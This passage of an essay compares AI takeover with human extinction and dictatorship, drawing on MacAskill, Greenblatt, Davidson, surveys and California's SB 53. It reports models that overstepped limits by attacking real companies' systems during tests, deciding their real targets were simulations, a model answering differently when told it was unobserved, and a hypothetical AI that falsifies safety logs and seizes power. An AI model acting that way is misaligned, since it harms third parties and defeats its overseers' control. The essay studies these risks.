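A model's values also seem to be linked. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that this misalignment spreads widely but unevenly. They could predict how well aligned a model's answer to a question would be after the narrow training from its internal activity on that question before the training. They also tried different training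 schedules, but found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

Training that damages one value in a real model may also damage others. This complicates the arithmetic of value fragility, which changes one score and holds the others fixed. Improvements can spread too. When Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, the change carried over to new situations.

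Some of the best evidence about how AI systems behave comes from accidents. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The models were supposed to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. The instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's live database.

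Mythos 5 had the value that should have stopped it. Early on, it wrote in its reasoning that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack on the real world and not okay. It then concluded that it was in a simulation and carried on. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way. This resembles the stretching of "honest" in AI 2027. The model keeps its rule against harming people but treats almost nothing as real enough for the rule to apply.

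Anthropic also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload, adding signs that the target was real. In 88% of these reruns, up from about 11%, the model acknowledged that the target might be real, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as before. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route. A reminder to stay within the task stopped it 90% of the time if given immediately before its next action, and 40% of the time if given three turns earlier.

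Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake, recognising that its target was a real company but assuming it had permission to attack. It engaged with the target in 69% of reruns. A notice forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and a firm instruction reduced it to zero.

Newer models did better in a simulated version of the test. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated the situation as fake in some way, which it was, so it is unclear how much these rates reflect the models' values. In the real incidents, Anthropic found no evidence that any model had goals beyond its assigned task or had tried to avoid oversight. The models seem to have had fairly ordinary values that were too weak to make them interrupt a task.

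### From today's models to an AI in power

An AI that had taken over the world would be atypical, because it would already have defied people on an enormous scale. Evidence about AI models in general could therefore make its values look better than they are.

Suppose 900 out of 1,000 AI systems care about people. If 1% of those 900 and 50% of the other 100 would seize power given the chance, then 9 caring systems and 50 uncaring ones would seize it. Only about 15% of the systems that took power would care about people, although 90% of all the systems do.

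The size of this selection effect depends on how hard it is to take over. If it were easy enough that 30% of the caring systems would do it, perhaps believing it was for our own good, along with 90% of the others, then 270 of the 360 systems in power would care about people. That is 75%, not far below the original 90%. A difficult and bloody takeover would therefore be much stronger evidence than an easy one that the AI doesn't care about people.

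The effect also doesn't apply to all values equally. A love of music or mathematics does little to stop an AI from seizing power, so an AI in power could easily have both. Respect for what other people want is a direct obstacle to seizing power, so an AI in power probably has little of it or lets other goals override it. That respect is also the value that could have protected all the others. A reader who commented on Greenblatt's notes at Redwood Research thought that any remaining concern for humans would almost always be degraded, with crude simulated humans saying "amazing work" around the clock. These simulated humans resemble the office creatures in AI 2027.

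Even without the selection effect, a model's present preferences might not last. When Agent-4 designs its successor, it has to decide which of its preferences are real goals and which are mere urges, and it leaves most of that for later. A test of 500 short descriptions can't show how a model would eventually decide, or what it would choose if it could rearrange a galaxy. A model's statements about itself may also depend on who it expects to read them. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether it was causing real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when the question was described as private.

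A better test would use models that resemble the ones likely to seize power. Anthropic has made one that comes a little closer, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained on tasks that encourage cheating. It carried out a simulated attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models Anthropic tested did so. Researchers could give a model like this the 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used and see which human preferences it still has.

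## Comparing a takeover with extinction and with human tyranny

Whether an AI takeover would be a disaster for the long term depends partly on the alternative. An AI civilisation with some decent values might be much worse than a good human one, but better than a galaxy that stays empty after a pandemic kills everyone, or one that a human dictator rules forever with an obedient AI.

### A judgement about quality

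William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) starts from a common doubt about trying to improve the far future, which is that the effects of most actions seem to fade over time. Parliaments repeal laws, empires fall, and after a million years it may make no difference who won a particular war. Extinction looks like an exception because it is permanent. Someone who thinks this way may decide to work only on preventing extinction, because that requires believing only that some civilisation is better than none.

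MacAskill points out that this reasoning doesn't support preventing an AI takeover. An AI that disempowered or even killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of its own, so anyone who thinks the takeover is bad for the long term must think that the AI civilisation would be worse than the human one. MacAskill suspects that most readers do think so. But then they can't say that comparing civilisations is hopeless. MacAskill sees no strong reason to have a view about AI rule but not about whether the US or China comes to dominate the world this century.

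You could object that human-run futures are all fairly similar, while an AI-run future might contain nothing we would recognise. MacAskill answers that human-run futures probably still vary dramatically in value. I think the objection shows only that the comparison with AI may be easier to make, though it is still a comparison between two civilisations.

MacAskill also argues that events other than extinction can have lasting effects on the future's value. He looks for events that could easily have gone differently, and whose effects last for a meaningful share of civilisation's lifetime and predictably change how good the future is. AI could produce such effects through lock-in, even if a government did not have permanent control at the start. A government that could secure its rule for ten years might use that time to find a way to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill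 guesses that events this century will remove about a third of the variance (the spread of possibilities) in the future's value, and that most of that third will come from things other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI.

### Who would come after us

Preventing human extinction is also partly about the quality of the future, because another civilisation might take our place. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks there is a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually build a technological civilisation, since hundreds of millions of years would remain before Earth becomes uninhabitable. If no other species built one, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos.

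If the first figure is exactly 50%, the chance of a replacement civilisation is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. If replacements would on average be as good as we are, preventing extinction is worth 75% less than if nobody came after us.

Suppose a future run by humans or by a replacement is worth 10 and an empty one is worth 0. Human extinction then leaves an expected value of 7.5, so preventing it gains only 2.5. Now suppose Harbour, the port-running AI, takes over and spreads through space. If it covers the planet in docks, no other animal is likely to build a civilisation there. In a footnote to *Better Futures*, the essay series that includes this argument, MacAskill (2025) says an AI civilisation would plausibly keep aliens out as well. The only value left is that of Harbour's own future.

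If the AI's future is worth 0, preventing the takeover gains 10, four times as much as preventing extinction. If it is worth 5, preventing the takeover gains 5. The takeover is worse than extinction whenever the AI's future is worth less than 7.5. On these numbers, the arrival of an AI civilisation 70% as good as a human one would be worse for the long term than a virus that killed every human but spared the chimpanzees. On the impartial view, it would not help much if Harbour kept everyone alive.

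The threshold of 7.5 depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance of a replacement | What extinction leaves |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's rough odds | 75% | 7.5 |
| Other animals have only a 5% chance | 52.5% | 5.25 |
| No aliens will ever come | 50% | 5 |
| The disaster kills all life on Earth | 50% | 5 |
| Other animals have a 5% chance and no aliens will come | 5% | 0.5 |
| Replacements are half as good as humans | 75% | 3.75 |
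| Replacements are twice as good as humans | 75% | 15 |

In each row, a takeover that shuts out replacements is worse than extinction if the AI's future is worth less than the right-hand figure.

I use 5% to illustrate Mogensen's doubt, in Tremlett's symposium, that any other animal would build up technology as we have. Mogensen draws on Russell Powell's book *Contingency and Convergence*. As far as anyone knows, a culture like ours has evolved only once, whereas eyes have evolved many times. MacAskill adds that the most likely ways for intelligent life on Earth to end would also threaten the planet's long-term habitability, making it harder for other animals to take our place.

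The last row shows that extinction could even be an improvement. With a 75% chance of replacement, it would be one if replacements are worth more than about 13.3. So on the impartial view, the case for preventing human extinction depends on the replacements not being much better than us. We treat them as exactly as good as us because we know almost nothing about them. They might be worse, whatever their character, because they could lose control of their own AI. If half of them did, and the resulting AI futures were worthless, extinction would leave an expected value of 3.75.

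The calculation also assumes the AI expands beyond Earth. If Harbour killed everyone and then broke down, leaving Earth habitable, replacements would have the same chance as after any other extinction. If it ruled Earth forever but never left, aliens could still settle nearly everywhere else.

### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill's wider aim in the series is to compare preventing catastrophes with making good futures better. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement written with Phil Trammell, does this with a model in which the expected value of the future is roughly S × F. S, or Surviving, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. F, or Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if we survive, as a share of the best feasible future.

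MacAskill uses 80% for S and 10% for F, which are close to his own views. The future is then worth 8% of the best feasible one. If people removed every risk to survival, it would be worth 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. If they made every surviving future as good as possible and left the risks alone, it would be worth 80%, a gain of 72 points. The second gain is 36 times the first. In general, the ratio is

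S(1 − F) / [F(1 − S)]

The ratio is 361 if S is 95% and F is 5%, and 9 if S is 50% and F is 10%. The two problems are equally large when S equals F, so with F at 10%, survival is the larger problem only if its probability is below 10%. The ratio compares only the size of the problems, and MacAskill is less sure that anyone can do much about flourishing.

The figure of 10% depends on whether a bigger good future is always proportionally better. If value grows in proportion to resources, a peaceful, wealthy civilisation that fills the solar system for five billion years but never goes further achieves almost nothing of what is possible, because about 10²² stars are within reach. In the symposium, MacAskill found that hard to believe. The same assumption implies that a 10% chance of a civilisation twenty times as large, with a 90% chance of extinction, is better than the certainty of the smaller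 one, because the gamble has twice the expected value (0.1 × 20 = 2).

If value instead levels off at some point, many ordinary good futures might be close to the best. Suppose F is 90% and S is still 80%. Perfect survival then adds 18 points and perfect flourishing adds only 8, so the ratio of the flourishing gain to the survival gain falls from 36 to about 0.44.

The model counts some takeovers as failures to survive even when nobody dies. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill's summary of the first essay for Forethought, includes disempowerment by a valueless superintelligence in "not-Surviving", along with extinction from a biological catastrophe. This makes sense on the impartial view if the AI future is worth about nothing, but the model needs another category if that future is worth something.

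Suppose that 18 of the 20 percentage points of non-survival are takeovers and the other 2 are extinctions from other causes. Suppose also, leaving replacements aside for now, that the best feasible future has a value of 100 and the average human-run future has a value of 10.

| | AI future worth 0 | AI future worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the future | 8 | 8.9 |
| Gain from preventing every takeover | 1.8 | 0.9 |
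| Gain from preventing every other extinction | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Gain from making every human-run future the best feasible | 72 | 72 |

If AI futures are worth nothing, preventing takeovers accounts for nine-tenths of the value of survival. If AI futures are worth 5, preventing takeovers is worth half as much. Improving AI futures is also a serious alternative to preventing takeovers, because raising their value from 0 to 5 adds 0.9, as much as preventing half of the takeovers.

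A takeover valued at 5 is half as good as the average human-run future, so it is also odd to call it a failure to survive. Counting takeovers as survival instead moves 18 percentage points from one category to the other. S rises to 98%, F falls to about 9.1%, and the ratio jumps to about 490, even though the risks and the values of the outcomes are the same.

Replacements cause a further problem, because MacAskill sets the value of near-term extinction at 0. On his own rough odds, extinction leaves three-quarters of the value of a human-run future. If extinction is the zero point, a worthless takeover that prevents replacements must score well below zero. The two-factor model helps show how much room there is for improvement, but it treats extinction and such a takeover as equal, although MacAskill's other argument puts them far apart.

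Few people are likely to work on making AI-run futures better. MacAskill thinks there is hardly any interest, even latent, in getting a misaligned AI to produce a somewhat better future if it kills everyone. By contrast, he infers that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point chance of a catastrophe that killed them all, since US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. Tremlett doubted that a figure designed for much smaller trade-offs can be applied to one this large.

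### Greenblatt's ranking

Ryan Greenblatt's comment on Tremlett's announcement of the 2025 debate week puts the main possibilities in a single order. From best to worst, his rough guess was:

1. a fairly enlightened human society that shares his moral outlook and spreads power widely
2. human control about as democratic as today
3. a human dictator
4. human extinction that spares other primates, which probably build a civilisation within 10 to 100 million years
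5. the destruction of all life on Earth, with no AI left behind
6. a misaligned AI takeover
7. the destruction of all life on Earth in a universe with no aliens to use our region
8. various futures with extreme suffering

Greenblatt ranks the destruction of life on Earth above a takeover if aliens may come and below it if there are none. In an example in the same comment, aliens have about a 50% chance of being able to settle most of the region we could have reached, and they share our preferences substantially more than the AI systems do. If an alien civilisation would be worth 10, destruction is worth 5 in expectation when aliens may come and 0 when there are none. Greenblatt's ranking therefore holds for any AI future worth more than 0 and less than 5.

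This requires aliens to be better successors than AI, which is far from obvious. Aliens would have evolved, as we did, and perhaps raised children and depended on one another. But they would never have read a word of human writing, while our AI systems learn from almost all of it. The best reason for siding with Greenblatt is probably that seizing the world is itself evidence against an AI's values, and we have no such evidence against the aliens. (Greenblatt adds that the settlers might be misaligned AI systems that the aliens had built, which weakens the case for them.)

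Greenblatt's ranking also depends little on how many people survive. He expected most takeovers to leave some humans alive, yet he ranked takeover below two outcomes in which every human dies.

### A human dictator or an AI

Greenblatt ranked a human dictator three places above a misaligned AI. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, leans the other way in its 2025 essay *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*.

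A dictator with advanced AI could be much worse than the tyrants Russell expected people to outlive. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind into a computer, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Such a regime might also need little surveillance, because the ruler could design new citizens to approve of it. A dictator might still reflect and give up power, but moral progress often depends on having to answer people who disagree, and a dictator could avoid such people entirely.

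Davidson first compares the average human with the average AI. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and life still does. Developers try to reward AI models only for good behaviour, and they can watch a model far more closely than anyone can watch a child. Davidson therefore expects future AI systems to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

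But the people or AI systems that take over the world would not be a random sample. Suppose we score values out of 100, with people spread evenly between 40 and 60 and AI systems spread evenly between 30 and 90. The average AI system has better values than the average person, at 60 against 50. If only those below 45 would seize power, however, the AI systems that do so have worse values on average than the people who do, at 37.5 against 42.5, because AI systems' values vary more.

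Davidson thinks this picture is too harsh on AI. Whether an agent seizes power depends more on its respect for law and other people's freedom than on the kind of future it wants. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI cooperative, but only moderate evidence that its other values were bad.

Davidson worries that the people who try to rule the world will tend to be narcissists and psychopaths. A human ruler may be sadistic or want revenge, while an AI with strange goals would have no particular reason to torture anyone. An AI whose goals are close to human values but slightly wrong might still cause terrible suffering without wanting to be cruel. But a human ruler who already has everything has less reason to hurt people for gain. Davidson also puts a lot of weight on competence, because an AI able to seize the world would probably avoid disastrous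 mistakes in handling threats. This argument seems weaker because, as he notes, a dictator who followed AI advice could do equally well.

Davidson's main doubt about his own view concerns how developers will train future systems. If they train mostly on tasks that a program can score, they will reward drives such as making steady progress and avoiding anything that isn't strictly necessary. A counselling AI might still get plenty of training in kindness, but a logistics AI might get only a little. By this reasoning, Harbour is one of the worst candidates to run the world. Davidson thinks such systems might waste large parts of the future, though he still expects them to create a lot that humans would value.

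LessWrong readers disagreed about Davidson's essay *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard, because the difficulty affects both how likely an AI is to take over and how bad its values would be. Another pointed out that an AI is much more likely than a human ruler to kill everyone, since almost no competent human wants that. Someone replied that no human has ever had enough power to do without other people. Hitler needed supporters, but a ruler who could replace everyone with more agreeable machines might do so. Others doubted this because, beyond food and safety, people mostly want things from other humans, such as their love or fear.

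Distance might also limit the damage a dictator does. One reader observed that power-hungry people usually care about their surroundings and rarely about other galaxies, so life near the dictator might be dreadful while most of the universe was fairly pleasant. Someone else replied that a ruler who wanted to live as long as possible would send probes to store all the energy within reach, leaving none for free people.

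I find Davidson's point about cruelty more convincing than the conclusion he leans towards overall. The 2026 incidents in which Claude models attacked real companies while pursuing their assigned tasks fit his worry about training fairly well. An AI like that might fill a galaxy with something pointless without hating anyone. That is a reason to prefer the human dictator if you mainly fear an empty future, and the AI if you mainly fear torture.

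### If people now alive come first

All these rankings are based on long-term effects. In his summary, MacAskill accepts that not wanting yourself and your loved ones to die is an important reason to prevent catastrophes, but he leaves it out because he is writing only about the long-term future.

Someone who cares only about people now alive would reorder Greenblatt's list. People who die gain nothing if another primate species evolves 50 million years later or if aliens arrive, so the three outcomes that kill everyone without a takeover tie, apart from how painful the deaths are. Takeover moves above them because Greenblatt expects it to kill about half of humanity on average. Takeovers vary so much, though, that it would be better to rank different kinds separately. One that kills everyone would rank near the bottom with the other extinctions, while one that leaves people safe and comfortable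 might rank just below democratic human rule, or level with it for someone who gives no weight to self-government.

How a human dictatorship compares with an AI takeover or extinction depends on what the dictator does. A ruler who killed a tenth of humanity and left the rest in reasonable comfort would be better for people now alive than an average takeover, but a sadist who kept everyone alive to torture them would be worse than extinction.

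Other views give weight to the wellbeing of whoever will exist, but none to creating happy people. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher who took part in Tremlett's symposium, summed this up as "Make people happy, not make happy people". He thinks preventing extinction saves billions of lives, but that improving our descendants' lives could help vastly more beings if we survive. He would therefore care much more about whether an AI civilisation contained misery than about whether it was empty.

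MacAskill objected that almost anything we do changes who is born later, so we can't benefit particular future people. But he noted that distant aliens will exist whatever we do, so we could benefit them by leaving them resources. If views that see no value in creating new lives extend beyond humans, then even on those views, a takeover that denied aliens those resources could wrong them.

Mogensen argued in the same discussion that adding a happy person can't be neutral. His argument uses four possible worlds. The numbers show how well each person's life goes, and a dash means that the person never exists. (The names are mine.)

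| World | Ann | Bob | Cat | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | – | – |
| B | 5 | – | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | – |
| D | 5 | −2 | 6 | – |

B seems better than A, since it replaces Bob's bad life with two good ones. C seems exactly as good as B, because it has the same number of people at the same welfare levels. D has the same people as C and the same total welfare, so someone who adds up welfare within a fixed population should think D is at least as good as C. D is therefore better than A. But the only difference between A and D is that D also contains Cat, who is happy.

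Lukas Gloor, another commenter, rejected a single ranking of all four worlds. If the people in C and D already exist, we can compare what happens to them, but if nobody exists yet, Gloor thinks either choice is defensible and a further option could change the answer. Mogensen's reply to a similar argument from St Jules was that the worlds might come about without anyone choosing between them. Someone who accepts Mogensen's argument has to give some weight to the happy people a future might contain, but could still give more to the eight billion people already alive.

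## Whether to keep the division between extinction and dystopia

People who warn the public about AI still use the division drawn for nuclear war, and their best-known warning mentions only extinction. The sentence that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed in May 2023 begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and puts that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, listed disempowerment with misinformation and malicious use among the "immediate" risks, apart from the threat to human existence. The comparison with nuclear war makes it easy to think of AI as a bomb that might kill everyone but would not run the planet afterwards.

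Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, objected that the history of technology suggests the greatest risks come from the people who control it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which covers more of these worries. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Its list of concerns starts with "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment", goes on to lost freedom, dignity and control, and ends with extinction. The signatories, as Hardin lists them in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), range from Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. People who disagree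 about which of these harms is worst could all sign, because the same ban would prevent any of them.

News reports often fail to distinguish extinction from dystopia. In September 2026 a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, then named Christiano among the pioneers who backed the warning. But Christiano had written of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", and had earlier estimated only about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions of people.

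The public can tell the two apart when pollsters ask about them separately. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity and 63% that it would become too advanced for humans to control. So at least one respondent in ten thought loss of control was at least somewhat likely but did not think the same of extinction.

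### One question for two outcomes

The best-known survey of AI researchers puts both outcomes in one question. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and asked many of them for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question had three versions, and each researcher saw at most one.

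| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a disaster, so it should not be more likely than all of them together. Yet the researchers who considered only loss of control gave higher answers. The wording may have brought a particular story to mind. Grace and colleagues warn that seemingly minor wording changes can have large effects. Also, only 15% of the people they contacted took part.

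Even careful answers to this question would be hard to interpret. Suppose one researcher gives AI takeover a 20% chance and thinks a quarter of takeovers would kill everyone, while another gives it a 6% chance and thinks 90% of takeovers would. They nearly agree about extinction, at 5% and 5.4%, but if they count every takeover as severe disempowerment, they will answer 20% and 6%. The word "similarly" also calls for a value judgement, because a respondent who thinks people lose little when they have no control but live comfortably would leave those futures out.

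People who repeat the results tend to drop the second half of the question. Grace and colleagues caption their own results table as the probability that AI causes human extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls the 14.4% mean an "extinction risk" and, in the same passage, warns that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, ran it again in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as coming soon. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a slightly altered version of the question with the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range. People who attend an event about existential risk are probably more worried than most, and because the question again combined extinction and dystopia, the answers don't show which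 one worried them.

### What California counts as a catastrophe

SB 53, a California law enacted in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish plans for managing "catastrophic risk". Under the definition in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law, this is a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in lost or damaged property, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of the following:

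- give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Under this definition, an AI that escapes control is therefore not in itself a catastrophe. The rules on reporting "critical safety incidents" go somewhat further, requiring developers to report a loss of control that injures even one person. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring outside a test, if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

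These rules would probably cover the sudden takeover by Harbour, the port-running AI. Its developer might have had to report the falsified safety logs, and the seizure of the world's ports would easily cause more than $1 billion in damage. In a slower version, Harbour never breaks a law. Shipping companies and then governments hand it one decision after another for twenty years, until nobody else knows how to keep food shipments moving. No single incident hurts anyone, so the takeover never reaches the threshold.

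Lawmakers have a good reason to count deaths and dollars: a court can check both, while there is no agreed way to measure how much control humanity has over its future. The gap may last, though, because "catastrophic risk" is not one of the definitions in the law that California's Department of Technology must consider updating. The department must make its recommendations by January 2027 and every year after that.

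The table sets the law beside the two public statements and the survey.

| | Deaths | Loss of control | Values that shape the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety statement | Only if everyone dies | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Only if everyone dies | Yes, with lost freedom and dignity | Not mentioned |
| Grace and colleagues | Only if everyone dies | Only if permanent and about as severe as extinction | Not mentioned |
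| SB 53, in AGORA | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Only if it leads to death, injury or large losses | Not mentioned |

### Reasons to keep extinction separate

Everyone understands what it would mean for all humans to die, and can oppose it without a theory of value. Many people also fear it. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (September 2026) reported another poll showing this. A campaigner who talked instead about "the values that shape the long-term future" would quickly lose most audiences.

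Even people who study the loss of control sometimes put extinction first. One of the researchers behind the work on gradual disempowerment, quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, thinks other resilience efforts are pointless if humanity dies out. The researcher also expects that people could lose all their power and then go extinct, either quickly or gradually. On that view, disempowerment is partly a stage on the way to extinction, which is a reason to watch for it early.

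The two outcomes also need different evidence. People live all over the world in very different conditions, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would fail everywhere, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues. Permanent disempowerment could come about through growing dependence, without any disaster. Joining the two in one phrase makes it easy to use evidence for disempowerment to support the harder claim of extinction. For example, an AI that outperforms every human manager is some evidence that people might hand over control, but very little evidence about whether anyone would survive in a remote region like Patagonia.

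Another reason to treat extinction separately is that it is permanent. In a May 2026 post, Hutchinson wrote that it seems extremely hard to do anything now that predictably changes the world trillions of years from now, but that preventing extinction clearly has effects that continue indefinitely. Hutchinson is a longtermist, someone who gives great moral weight to people in the distant future.

In a comment on the post, Ben Millwood pointed out that this works only if the risk of extinction is high now and later falls to almost nothing. If the risk stayed at 10% a century forever, saving humanity today would give it about a thousand more years on average. People who expect the risk to fall usually point to space settlements, which no single disaster could reach. But if distance protects people from extinction, it may also protect their ideas and forms of government from change. Hutchinson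 already concedes in the post that extinction a few decades later would cancel the effect of preventing it now, and that there is some chance of locking in values for a very long time.

### What the division hides

MacAskill's reply to Hutchinson was that AI safety "is about who we want to guide the future", and not about whether there will be a long-term future. In most cases where AI takes power from humanity, he expects the human species to continue, and in essentially all of them he expects the AI to spread into space. He gave a less than 1% chance that something happens by 2100 that prevents life from Earth from ever reaching the stars. He gave a more than 50% chance to an event in the same period that meaningfully changes the long-term value of the civilisation that comes from Earth. (Some such events would have effects that nobody could predict, which lowers the second figure, but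 in his view not by enough to matter.)

Two commenters questioned these claims. One asked whether the 1% allowed for weapons not yet invented and for mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Tristan Katz thought there were compelling arguments that disempowerment would most likely end in human extinction. If Katz is right, MacAskill is too optimistic about survival, but most of his point still holds, because an AI that killed everyone and then settled the galaxy would still be guiding the future.

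Lucas Tucker suggested that if AI safety is about who guides the future, perhaps it should be more about giving power to the right people than about aligning any particular system. Both seem necessary. Alignment helps determine whether any human can steer what AI systems do, and politics determines which humans can. If developers aligned AI perfectly and a dictator then took control of it, humanity would avoid extinction but might still lose most of what the future could have held.

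### Why longtermists worry less about extinction

In her post, Hutchinson tried to explain why longtermists now focus less on extinction than they did a decade ago, and more on dangers such as a small group of people using AI to seize power. She found three changes in the world that could justify this shift.

Alignment looks more promising than many expected. Ten years ago, it seemed plausible that AI systems would not be able to understand human goals at all, but today's models can usually work out what someone wants from a short, vague request. When they misbehave, for example by cheating to complete a task, their reasons are often easy to understand. More people also work on the problem now, so one more person may make less difference.

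AI has also progressed steadily and fairly fast, which may give ambitious people enough time to plan how to exploit superintelligence but leave institutions too little time to stop them. If superintelligence had appeared within days, nobody would have had time to make such plans, and if progress had been very slow, governments could have adapted. Finally, Hutchinson thought the US government was in a worse state than people might have expected, with less respect for the separation of powers and unusual hostility to safety legislation.

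Hutchinson was unsure how much weight these reasons deserve. Longtermists might also have shifted their priorities because the turmoil on OpenAI's board made the pursuit of power more vivid, because American politics had become more divided, or because more of the public will support work on concentrated power. None of these would show that the new priority is correct. New technology has also often upset the balance of power, so very fast progress might undo a dictatorship as easily as entrench one. She ended up giving somewhat more priority to dangers other than extinction, but she worried that she was partly deferring to the mood around her.

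The evidence that a shift has happened is thin. MacAskill cited a survey of 16 people at a February 2026 meeting on existential security, but warned that the sample was small and self-selected. Respondents ranked human concentration of power through AI first, misaligned power-seeking AI second and biological risks fifth. MacAskill estimates that AI safety still receives between ten and a hundred times as much money and work as preventing extreme concentration of human power, so the change in interest could be a sensible correction even if extinction is the bigger danger.

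### Whether the label changes what anyone should do

The division may matter less than it seems, because the same work could prevent both outcomes. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that your actions probably shouldn't depend much on whether a takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of killing everyone. People would lose power in either case, and the future would probably be much worse.

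Dan Keys made a similar point in a comment on Tremlett's announcement of the 2025 debate week. A serious car crash is terrible both because you might die and because your life might be much worse if you survive, and nobody has to decide which of these is the real reason to drive carefully. The same is true of serious illnesses, and of many past wars in which the losers faced death or conquest. Preventing AI takeover might likewise be the best way both to avoid extinction and to improve the futures in which people survive. Tremlett advised people to vote according to where most of the value came from. Two people doing identical work could then vote on opposite sides, which somewhat supports Keys's point.

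The argument works well for anything that makes a takeover less likely. Hutchinson accepts that many measures, such as a pause in AI development or protections for whistleblowers, help against both extinction and tyranny. A dictatorship might lead to an AI takeover. Another commenter, Bella, suggested that a ruler who relies on AI to stay in power might give it more and more control.

How we sort outcomes into extinction and dystopia matters for two kinds of decisions about AI. Some concern measures that would not prevent a takeover but would affect what happens during one, as a seat belt does not prevent a crash but protects people in it. Others are choices between preventing a takeover and preventing something else.

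Pandemic defence is the clearest example. Tobias Häberli announced a biodefence fellowship at Pivotal, which also runs one on AI safety. He described the new fellowship as more narrowly focused on avoiding extinction than most AI safety projects. Suppose a funder can cut either the chance of a pandemic that kills everyone or the chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point. If the average takeover kills half of the eight billion people alive, as Greenblatt guesses, the pandemic work saves 80 million lives in expectation and the AI work saves 40 million.

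On the impartial view, preventing the takeover can instead matter more than preventing the pandemic, because a replacement civilisation might follow the pandemic but probably not the takeover. Using MacAskill's rough odds and assuming the AI future is worthless, preventing the takeover is worth four times as much. A funder who asked only which disaster kills everyone would fund the pandemic work without noticing that the views disagree.

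The division also affects how someone compares misaligned AI with human misuse of AI. Hutchinson notes that a focus on extinction favours work on misalignment, because an AI may have goals that don't involve people, while most human rulers need other people to get what they want. Someone more concerned about which values last might give equal attention to would-be dictators.

Shaping the values of an AI that might escape control is the closest thing we have to a way of limiting the damage a takeover would do to the long-term future. Suppose Harbour's developers can give it extra training that leaves it with some care for other minds. If it takes power anyway and would have spared Earth without the training, the training saves nobody on Earth, but it might determine whether the rest of the galaxy contains empty ports or happy lives. Work on "AI character" came sixth in MacAskill's survey.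 It may also involve a trade-off. An AI with firm values of its own might refuse to help a dictator, but it might also resist developers who try to correct it. An AI that always obeys would accept correction, but it would also help a dictator who controlled it.

### What could replace it

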